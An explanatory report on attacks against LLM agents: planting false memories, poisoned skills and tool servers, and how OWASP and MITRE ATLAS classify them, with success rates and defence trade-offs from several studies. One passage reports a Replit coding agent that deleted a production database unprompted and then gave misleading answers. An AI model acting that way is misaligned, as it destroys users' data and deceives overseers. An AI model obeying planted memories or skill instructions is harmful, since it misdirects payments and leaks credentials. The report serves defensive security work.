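# Less common attacks on LLM agents, and which deployments they concern

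## What LLM agents are and how attacks on them are sorted

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step until the task is done. The model is a neural network that, on its own, can only produce text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software around it, called the runtime, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and keeps the agent's state between steps. People now use agents to write code, answer customers, sort mail and make purchases.

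Two kinds of attack on agents get most of the attention: jailbreaks, where the user persuades the model to ignore its restrictions, and indirect injection, where the agent follows instructions placed in a web page or an email. Attackers and researchers have also planted false memories in agents, published malicious extensions, run up victims' bills, inferred an agent's activity from encrypted traffic, passed instructions from one agent to the next, poisoned training data, and put misleading signs in front of agents that process images.

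### One task, step by step

Suppose an employee of a small wholesaler asks the firm's office agent to check whether the packaging supplier's latest invoice matches the order and, if it does, to schedule the payment.

The runtime first builds the model's input, called the context. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the employee's request, and some notes from persistent memory (information the agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones). One note is that the firm pays on the last working day of the month. All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens.

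The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that gives the name of a tool (here, mailbox search) and its arguments. The runtime, not the model, runs the search, using whatever access the firm gave the agent. It then adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The supplier's email is now in the same sequence as the employee's request. Labels mark which text came from whom, and developers train models to respect them, but nothing guarantees that a model will.

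Next the agent needs the order. It reaches the order database through a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling such tools. The wholesaler installed this server but didn't write it. It also installed a skill, a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. This skill explains how to check an invoice against a partial delivery, and its instructions also go into the context. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on its users' own systems, and found that third-party skills ran with the agent's full privileges and could write directly to its persistent memory.

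The invoice is a scan, so the agent sends it to a second agent that reads documents, which returns a few lines of text. The amounts match. The runtime shows the employee the proposed payment, the employee approves it, and the payment tool schedules it. The agent then saves a new note that this supplier puts the order number in the subject line, and next month's session will start with that note in the context.

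Model providers usually charge per token, for input as well as output, and the runtime resends the context at every step. If the first call has 5,000 input tokens and each tool result adds 2,000, four calls use 5,000 + 7,000 + 9,000 + 11,000 = 32,000 input tokens, though some providers may discount repeated text. The wholesaler pays for these tokens, so a supplier can raise the wholesaler's bill by sending a longer email.

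Agent security differs from chatbot security because of the loop. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) points out that many failures of a standalone model end at its output unless a person or another program acts on it. In an agent, a bad decision can alter memory or trigger a tool that changes something outside the agent. The agent then reads the changed state and bases later decisions on it.

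### Jailbreaks and indirect injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose input gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The model doesn't need tools or memory for this to work, so chatbots are vulnerable too, but an agent can carry out a forbidden task that a chatbot could only describe. Some catalogues use the word more broadly. The jailbreak entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also covers editing the weights of an open model to remove its refusals.

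In an indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them. Here the user is usually the victim. The attacker doesn't need an account with the wholesaler, only a way to get text to its agent, and any supplier can do that by sending an invoice. The attack works because the model receives the supplier's words and the employee's words in one sequence, and sometimes treats the supplier's words as if they had the employee's authority.

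### Route, component and harm

Lists of threats tend to mix different kinds of categories. "Indirect injection" describes how an attack gets in, "memory poisoning" describes the component it changes, and "data theft" describes the harm. A single attack can be all three, so people who treat these as alternatives will either count it three times or file it under whichever aspect they noticed first.

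Baek and colleagues get around this by giving each threat several labels. In their review of 66 studies, they record the surface an attack affects, the boundary through which it enters or spreads, and the security property it violates, which are roughly the component, the route and the harm. They also record the kinds of agent system on which researchers have tried it. Two of their examples, AiTM and MAMA, show why one label isn't enough. Both concern attacks that run between agents, but AiTM tested whether an attacker who tampers with messages can redirect what the agents do, while MAMA tested how much private information an attacker can get out of them. Agents linked in a chain did particularly badly in AiTM, yet in MAMA chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less. The studies measured different harms and differed in other ways too, so these results don't contradict each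 other, but they would seem to if someone filed both under "attacks between agents" and asked whether chains are safe.

Other recent surveys sort attacks in similar ways. *SoK* (2026) separates attackers' goals from their routes, and treats some goals, such as gaining extra privileges or a lasting foothold, as enablers of other goals. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts attacks into eight classes and separately codes each attack's delivery channel, target component, impact and persistence.

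The distinction matters most for false memories. In the wholesaler example, the supplier's email might contain an indirect injection that gets the agent to save a note with a wrong bank account for future payments. The route is indirect injection, the component is persistent memory and the harm is a misdirected payment. The payment might go out six weeks later, in a session where the agent reads nothing hostile. By then the employee may have deleted the email, which removes the injection but not the note, and a filter that scans incoming mail that day would find nothing.

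A malicious skill could also have written the same note, without any email. MITRE's *Memory* entry in ATLAS lists both direct injection (the hostile instructions come through the user's own input) and indirect injection as ways to plant such a note. Blocking one route therefore leaves the memory exposed to the others, and a deleted note can be planted again if its route is still open. Cleaning OpenClaw's memory would also have been hard. MITRE found that the agent stored web content, user commands and the output of skills identically, with no trust levels and no expiry date.

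MITRE describes a demonstration on OpenClaw by researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer. An indirect injection in a web page caused the agent to run a script, which planted instructions that went into the agent's later system prompts. This gave the attacker a lasting channel for new commands after a single visit to the page.

### The OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS

Two public catalogues come up constantly in this field. The first is from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its rankings of security risks in web software. In December 2025 it published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, crediting more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The table lists the ten entries under the names used in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The short descriptions follow the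 definitions that John Sotiropoulos, who chaired the list, gave in a January 2026 talk, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The last column is this report's interpretation of those definitions and is not part of OWASP's list.

| Entry | In brief | Attack or failure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | Attack |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Manipulation leads the agent to use a legitimate tool harmfully | Attack |
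| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits credentials or roles that the agent inherited | Attack |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside component is poisoned or fake | Attack |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input leads the agent to write or run unsafe code | Attack |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false content in the agent's memory, context or document store | Attack |
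| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Attack |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault or malicious event spreads through linked agents | Either |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker uses people's trust in the agent to win their approval | Attack, on a person |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Either |

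ASI08 and ASI10 are marked "either" because these failures can happen with or without an attacker. For ASI08, Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes ordinary traffic for a coordinated attack, after which other agents trust the alert and shut down parts of the network. The false alert could come from an attacker or from the model's own error, and the cascade would look the same. For ASI10, his example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that, without being attacked, invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Failures of this sort can do as much damage as any attack, but they belong to a different subject, the agent's reliability and alignment. As for ASI09, the people who approve an agent's actions can be deceived.

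The names in the OWASP list mix routes, components and harms. The supply chain is a route, memory is a component, and unexpected code execution is closer to a harm. This is fine for a checklist but makes the list less useful as a measure of what actually happens to agents. The launch post calls the ten risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but it attaches a named case to only six of them, and one of those, the takeover of an early agent called Auto-GPT, was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security. The ranking is expert judgement supported by some incidents. No entry is named for inflated bills or for eavesdropping on encrypted traffic. OWASP's separate list for LLM applications does better on inflated bills, with "Unbounded Consumption" in its 2025 edition, and also has an entry for poisoned training data.

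The second catalogue is MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, including Initial Access, Persistence, Exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and Impact. Because tactics are stages, one attack normally gets several entries, so ATLAS fits the split between route, component and harm better than a top ten does. In MITRE's OpenClaw report, for instance, prompt injection comes under Execution and memory poisoning under Persistence. Every technique requires an adversary, so ATLAS does not cover an agent that deletes a database unprompted.

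The ATLAS catalogue is changing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one joint project with companies added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that new versions of ATLAS now come out monthly.

Unlike the OWASP list, ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. In the July 2026 data, LLM Jailbreak is Realized, and LLM Prompt Self-Replication, in which a model's output carries the hostile prompt to other models, is Demonstrated.

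These grades are useful, but they can go out of date quickly. MITRE's OpenClaw report, dated 9 February 2026, graded poisoning an agent's memory as Demonstrated. The next day, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were already doing it to get their products recommended. The grades also don't show how common an attack is, since "Realized" means only that someone has carried it out in the real world at least once.

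### What "less common" means

This report calls an attack less common if people discuss or record it less often than jailbreaks and indirect injection. That is a poor guide to how much damage the attack does when it happens. For example, a single false memory about a bank account can do more damage than a thousand jailbreaks that produce rude text.

Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials, and found that they concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Researchers have therefore not neglected memory poisoning. But the studies gave less coverage to compromise that carries over from one session to another, although this is the main reason a poisoned memory is dangerous. Sixteen of the studies tested single agents, and only six tested several agents together. Baek and colleagues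 warn that these figures describe their selection and not the whole field, and the selection favours attacks that are easy to package as a public test.

Records of real incidents have a different bias. An attack can be missing from them because nobody tried it, because the agents lacked a feature it depends on, or because it succeeded and nobody noticed.

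## Planting false memories in an assistant

Microsoft calls it AI Recommendation Poisoning when a company plants favourable memories of itself in other people's AI assistants. For a February 2026 report on the practice, Microsoft spent 60 days reviewing links to assistants that appeared in email traffic. It found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that asked an assistant to remember a firm as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The companies included financial, health and legal services, recipe sites and a security vendor.

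Most major assistants accept web addresses that carry a prompt, so clicking such a link opens the assistant with the text already filled in. A company can put a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog whose link contains a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company. The reader gets the summary they wanted and has little reason to look at the rest of the prompt. If the assistant complies, the company's name is in its persistent memory when the reader asks weeks later which supplier to use.

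The company wrote the text, but it reaches the model through the user's input box, as if the user had typed it, so strictly speaking this isn't an indirect injection. A runtime that labels web pages and attachments as untrusted would not label this text.

According to Microsoft, every sender was a legitimate business. Microsoft traced the trend to a free code package and website plugins whose makers promise to "build presence in AI memory". The practice resembles search-engine optimisation, and the companies probably see it that way. It could still cause serious harm, since several prompts promoted health or financial sites. Some of the sites also host comments and forums, and an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers post there.

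Microsoft counted 50 different prompts that attempted the attack. The count doesn't cover clicks or stored memories, and links in email can't show what an assistant did after somebody clicked. Microsoft gives no success rate. It reports only that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot. The finding shows that real companies use this attack, but the evidence on how often it works comes from experiments.

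### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

An attacker profits from a false memory only if the agent saves it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. In the wholesaler's case, the agent has to save the note with the wrong bank account, the runtime has to retrieve it when somebody asks for a payment, and the model has to use that account instead of, say, the one on the invoice.

How hard the first step is depends on the runtime. In some assistants the model itself calls a memory tool. In others a second model, the memory manager, reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four occasions on which agents write to long-term memory:

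- some text explicitly asks for it
- the system prompt contains a standing policy to save useful information
- the runtime condenses a long session to free up space
- the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure

Only the first needs an instruction to save. In the other cases, false content only has to look worth keeping.

Runtimes also differ in how they retrieve memories. The simplest put every stored memory into the context. Others search for the memories closest in meaning to the request, or have a separate model pick the relevant ones.

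The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if written and retrieved).

Papers often emphasize just one of these factors. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026, revised in November) warn that a success rate conditional on retrieval is not an end-to-end rate, and that success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. For example, they report that an attack called InjecMEM succeeded in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved the planted memory, but in only 35.6% of all cases.

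### How often agents write a false memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages on models current in May 2026. The researchers built 700 pairs, each with a document (such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code) and a false memory for that document to plant. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances, which the paper calls behaviour. In the other 200, it concerned what an agent should do, such as where to upload exported files. The attacker controlled only the document and had no access to the model, the memory store or the later conversation.

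The table gives the share of false memories that each model wrote when it controlled its own memory tool. The last two columns give end-to-end success rates when the later request was on a related topic and a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. Pulipaka and colleagues report no end-to-end rates for DeepSeek.

| Model | Written: behaviour (%) | Written: agent action (%) | End to end: behaviour (%) | End to end: agent action (%) |
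| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 52.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 73.9 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safest in the write columns, but write rates depend on the set-up a model runs in as well as on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran three of the models inside imitations of each other's products, swapping the system prompt, the memory tool and the way documents appear in the context. GPT-5.5 wrote 97% of the false memories in the imitation of its own product, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 36% in the Claude-style set-up to 77% in the GPT-style one, though it still kept some of its resistance there, writing 56% of the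 agent-action memories compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. Each cell of this comparison rests on only 100 cases, but the differences are far too large to be noise. A company that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.5 therefore can't assume a write rate of either 97% or 1%.

The write rates were mostly lower when a separate memory manager did the saving. For behaviour, for example, they were 75.0% on GPT-5.5 and 13.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The manager received the user's question and the model's answer but not the document, so a false memory had to appear in the answer before it could be saved. In a smaller comparison of five inexpensive managers, the share of false memories saved ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main results used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they probably overstate the risk for a deployment with a stricter manager.

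Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public versions of four assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked on the same model in their simulation, so the results show that the simulation was fairly faithful to the real products. The match was worst for Gemini, which sometimes reported saving a memory when none appeared in the user's settings. The retest did not measure how often a new attack would work or whether the assistants later acted on the memory.

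### Retrieval and use

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues opened a new session without the hostile document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it retrieved 90 to 98% of the false ones for related requests. For unrelated requests, it retrieved 3 to 8% for behaviour and 13 to 18% for agent actions.

Once a false memory was in the context, the models often acted on it. When the later request was related to the memory, 60 to 89% of retrieved memories led to the action the attacker wanted. With unrelated requests, the models used 6 to 17% of the false memories. The abstract gives the 60 to 89% figure, the best-known from the paper, without mentioning that the requests were related. The introduction describes it as the share of memories that the agent retrieved, but the results put the corresponding retrieval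 rate at 94 to 98%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figure in that range, 60%, which would be misleading on its own. The researchers gave each model false memories whether or not it would have written them, so that they could measure use separately from writing. In the end-to-end analysis, Claude wrote three of 100 agent-action memories, then retrieved and acted on all three, so nearly all of its protection came from the writing stage.

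Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that models act on these memories because they look like useful context about the user. Consistent with this, memories that would make an agent leak data were among the hardest to plant, but each of the six models acted on them more often than on any other kind, in 44 to 67% of runs. An instruction to send files elsewhere looks suspicious in a stranger's document, but it can pass for the user's normal way of working when it is stored among their preferences.

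How often agents acted on the false memory also depended on the kind of work they did. Across all models, agents administering servers did so in 27 of 30 runs, and agents managing social media did so in 5 of 54.

### Multiplying the stages

The formula can be tried on GPT-5.5, using the false memories about behaviour and related later requests. The main results give a write rate of 99.8%, a retrieval rate of 92% and a use rate of 54%:

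0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 = 0.496, or 49.6%.

Pulipaka and colleagues followed the same 100 cases through all three stages. GPT-5.5 wrote all 100 memories, the memory-picking model retrieved 95, and GPT-5.5 used 58 of those 95 (61.1%), so the coupled figure is 58.0%.

Most of the gap comes from the use rate, which is 54% in one calculation and 61.1% in the other. The 54% covers all 100 false memories, including the few that the memory-picking model would have passed over. Those are presumably the least relevant, so GPT-5.5 would also be less likely to use them. Multiplying separately measured rates misses this link between the stages. But the link can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 54 uses were among the 95 retrieved memories, the use rate would only rise to 57%. The rest may be chance, since the confidence interval on the 54% is ten points either way. Multiplying the stage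 rates gives a reasonable first estimate, but an error of eight or nine points would not be surprising.

When the later request was related to the planted memory, the attack succeeded end to end in 41.0 to 73.9% of cases for behaviour and 3.0 to 66.0% for agent actions across the five models with coupled figures. For unrelated requests, the success rate was 0 to 5%.

That last range holds only when a separate model picks the memories. In a runtime that puts every memory into the context, which Pulipaka and colleagues call the most common approach, attack success on unrelated agent tasks reached 11%. They estimate up to 27.5% when the runtime searches for memories by similarity of meaning. Such a search always returns a fixed number of memories, however poor the match, and the results almost always included the false agent-action memories.

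### Whether true memories get in the way

In 2025 Dong and colleagues published MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), which targets agents whose users share a memory. The attacker is an ordinary user whose questions lead the agent to write and save a misleading record, which it later retrieves for someone else. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, by Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, MINJA got its records into memory more than 95% of the time and reached its goal more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Sunil's group suspected that these rates depended on the memory being nearly empty, and in January 2026 they reported a test of this.

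The agent answered questions about hospital patients, and the attack tried to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials when the agent's memory started empty. The researchers then added six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack now succeeded in 6% of trials when the agent retrieved three memories per question, 20% when it retrieved five, and 38% when it retrieved ten. The rates also rose on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, from 0% to 13% to 27%.

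The context had room for a limited number of memories, so true ones could take the false one's place. When the agent retrieved ten memories on GPT-4o-mini, the false one was always among them, but the model mostly followed the correct examples retrieved with it.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from one pair of patients, one question and two small models. Their agent also compared texts by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other), which favours records that repeat the targeted patient's number. Pulipaka and colleagues got a different result when they searched by meaning. In a store of 40 to 60 memories, the false one was among the top five for at least 90% of related requests.

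The two results are compatible if protection depends on the number of true memories about the same subject as the false one, rather than the total number. A wholesaler whose agent already holds several notes about a supplier's bank account would then be better protected than one whose agent holds a thousand notes about other things. None of these studies tested this directly. Existing memories also seem to help only after the false one has been stored, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that they had little effect on most write rates.

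### OpenClaw, Hermes and other agents

In June 2026, Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. On average, Hermes saved 67% of the false memories to its memory and OpenClaw saved 34%. In a follow-up session on a related topic, Hermes acted on 65% of those it had saved and OpenClaw on 17%. The paper's "attack success rate", which averages 50%, covers only the saving step. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the products gives an end-to-end rate of roughly 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

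Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the runtimes. Hermes has a broader policy on what to save, and it loads its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. These features make Hermes better at remembering its user, but also easier to poison. The gap was widest for false statements that contained no instruction, such as a made-up company procedure. Hermes saved 65% of these and OpenClaw saved 8%.

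OpenClaw's 5% shouldn't reassure its users much. It is an average for one model on default settings, and in many of the tests a label marked the hostile text as external data.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (July 2026) tested five memory systems: A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS. They built an office assistant around each, gave it a simulated working week of emails and meetings, and then sent it a false message by email or calendar invitation, such as a claim that a colleague had a new email address. The assistants stored about 98% of the false messages, because these systems keep nearly everything that comes in. The false memories then changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time, though the lowest average for any combination of system and model was 28%.

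ExpeL was the least affected. It treats its memories as examples of past work rather than as facts, so a false address influenced it less. But the same design made it follow a standard prompt-injection text in 92% of trials, while that text almost never worked against most of the others.

### Defences and their costs

Many deployments already scan incoming text for injected instructions, but these filters do poorly against memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four and found that they caught between 23% and 68% of such attacks. The best of them raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, while two others did so on about half. Even the best caught only 43% of the attacks that contained no explicit instruction. The drop was steeper when Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for injections. It caught 85% of the messages with a commanding tone but only 6% of those that politely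 described a false fact. A filter cannot tell from the words "our bank details have changed" that a message is an attack, because honest suppliers write the same sentence.

Pulipaka and colleagues had far better results with a scanner, which flagged nearly every hostile document and no harmless ones. The hostile documents all contained planted instructions, though, so the result doesn't apply to documents that only state falsehoods.

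An easier measure is to add a paragraph to the system prompt telling the model not to save something merely because a document contains an instruction to save it. A simple version stopped every attempt on Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly any on GPT-5.5. After an automated search improved the wording, no model saved more than 6.2% of the false memories. But when the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence, the rate rose again to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6 and 25.2% on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

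These warnings appear to interfere little with ordinary use. When asked directly to remember something, the defended models saved a memory 99.9% of the time, and the content was right 95% of the time. But the test was easy. None of the requests involved a document, so it doesn't show what happens when a user wants the assistant to remember a deadline from an attachment. The test also didn't include undefended models for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the 5% error rate came from the warnings.

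Another approach is to judge each memory before saving it. Sunil and colleagues gave every candidate a trust score and saved only those above a threshold. On GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned memories but left the memory empty. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. The same model ran the agent and scored the candidates, so text that misled it in one role tended to mislead it in the other.

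Torres and colleagues did better with a system that checks memories when they are saved and again when they are retrieved. In the strictest version of the first check, one model scores each candidate memory on seven points, including its source and whether it could redirect messages or leak information, and a second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. Together, the two checks brought average attack success below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest. In most cases the assistant lost little usefulness, though Llama also discarded many legitimate memories. Both checks require extra model calls, and Torres and colleagues didn't test the system against an attacker who knows how it works.

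Checks of this kind rely on the source of a memory, so a genuine note from an outside supplier looks just as untrustworthy as a forged one. In their survey, Lin and colleagues cite work in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources restored accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence. They also describe an alternative in which the agent keeps the note, records its source, and checks that source before any sensitive action. The wholesaler's agent could then remember the new account number but would need someone's confirmation before paying into it.

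Once a false memory is stored, someone has to find and remove it. Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which works if the assistant displays them and the false entry stands out. Agents that condense or rewrite their memories are harder to clean, because the false entry may already have shaped others. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with an agent that learned new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

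Deleting everything derived from a bad source can also remove much of what the agent usefully remembers. Lin and colleagues report on LinEra, a system that tracks which conversations each memory came from. When the agent had summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories and lowered its score on questions about past conversations from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories and lowered the score from 31.8 to 30.7.

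## Malicious skills, tool servers and packages

The wholesaler's agent checks invoices with a skill that somebody outside the firm wrote. If that skill also contained an instruction to forward every invoice to an outside address, a filter for injected instructions wouldn't help much, because a skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

An agent could in principle treat everything on a web page as information and obey none of it, but a skill is useful only if the agent follows its instructions. The defender therefore has to judge whether the user would want each instruction followed, which depends on what the skill is for. Reading the firm's bank details makes sense for a payment skill but would be suspicious for a weather forecast skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that trust in a skill depends on its stated purpose,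 the access it requests and the setting it runs in, as well as its code.

A user installs a malicious skill because they want what it offers, whereas an attacker who sets up a hostile page has to wait for an agent to visit it. The skill then has the agent's full privileges, as MITRE found with OpenClaw. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the skill can therefore act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. It also stays installed, and the agent loads it again whenever a task seems to fit its description.

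Much of this also applies to tool servers and the software packages that coding agents install, although the problems differ somewhat.

### ClawHub in early 2026

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koc and colleagues collected 67,453 skills from it at the end of May 2026, and only 10% included code files.

OpenClaw became popular suddenly. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues for the security company Snyk, reports that uploads of new skills were flat until the middle of January 2026 and had reached several hundred a day by early February. Nobody could have reviewed that many by hand, and there was little sign that anyone was trying. An early report on the attacks, OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto*, found no evidence that security tools scanned the listings (Clawdbot was OpenClaw's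 first name). Many of the harmful instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph of the skill.

*Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), summarises the first wave. Between 27 January and 1 February, more than 230 malicious skills appeared on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub, disguised as software such as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools. Their documentation included instructions to first install a companion program, which was malware.

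VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) describes the same pattern on a larger scale. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, had recently added an AI model that reads a whole skill and summarises what it does. By publication, VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills and found hundreds of malicious ones. A single publisher accounted for 314 skills, all of them malicious.

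That publisher described one of its skills as a source of financial data. No antivirus engine flagged the package, because it contained almost no code, only instructions to download and run another program to make the skill work. On a Mac, that program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Sixteen engines flagged the program.

In cases like this, the attacker used the skill to deceive a person, and the agent was hardly involved. Criminals have been persuading people to install fake prerequisites for decades, and a skill marketplace gave them a new place to do it. Other skills contained harmful instructions for the agent. ESET, a Slovak security company, describes a weather skill that also collected the user's session tokens and API keys (the codes that programs use to log in to services) and sent them to the attacker's server.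 Another developer's skill billed users for a feature that didn't exist yet.

An agent is useful to an attacker because it can run commands and may be less suspicious than its owner. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the original February version of the Snyk study, found malicious code patterns in all 76 confirmed malicious skills and prompt injection in 91% of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the injection prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject.

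ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal scan its skills and by adding its own review system, ClawScan, which can block a download. This seems to have helped, but between February and May Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts mentioned in Unit 42's report.

### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.3% to more than 18% in the table. The Koi Research figures are as Koc and colleagues report them, the two middle rows come from ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026), and the last row is from VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). The shares are calculated from the counts.

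| Survey | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | How the skills were judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi Research | Early in the year | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Audit of ClawHub |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Automated scan, then confirmation by hand |
| ESET | March | About 60,000 | About 600 | 1.0% | ESET's own scanning systems |
| ESET | May | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.33% | ESET's own scanning systems |
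| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | ClawHub's automated verdict |
| VirusTotal | October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% | VirusTotal's analysis of submitted skills |

Snyk's 1.9% is a minimum, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only skills that a person had confirmed were malicious, and they didn't have time to check everything their scanners flagged. Those scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 of the 3,984 skills, or 13.4%. If the scanners missed little, the true share in early February was between 1.9% and 13.4%. Koi's 11.9% is within that range, but Bitdefender's estimate from the same weeks, which Unit 42 puts at about 17%, is above it. The VirusTotal count also suggests that Snyk's count of 76 was far too low, since one publisher alone had 314 malicious skills on ClawHub at about the same time. Some of the 314 may be different versions of the same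 skill, which Snyk would have counted once.

ESET's definition of malicious looks broader than Snyk's in at least some respects, so a stricter definition may not explain why ESET's figure is 0.33% and Snyk's is 1.9%. ESET's malicious category included skills for attacking company networks, which hired security testers might use legitimately. It also included a video-scoring skill that read the user's API key for an apparently proper purpose, because the author could later have changed the skill to steal the key.

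The number of skills examined explains more of the difference. Snyk looked at a small marketplace during an attack, when one person uploading hundreds of files could shift the percentage by several points. ESET looked at several repositories over the following months. Between March and May, the number of malicious skills it found grew about fivefold, but the number it scanned grew fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell from 1.0% to 0.33%. If the totals are cumulative, about 2,400 of the 840,000 skills added in that period were malicious, or 0.29%. Part of the growth in skills scanned may come from ESET covering more repositories rather than people writing more skills.

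There were five times as many malicious skills in May as in March. The percentage fell because the number of harmless skills grew even faster, so the fall is not good news in itself.

ClawHub's 0.31% probably matches ESET's figure only by coincidence. Koc and colleagues weren't trying to measure how common malicious skills are. They took the latest public version of each skill, so their data excluded anything that ClawHub had already removed. The verdicts came almost entirely from a language model, GPT-5.5, which was given the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, SkillSpector (an NVIDIA tool that analyses what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do) and a program that looks for dangerous patterns in code and text.

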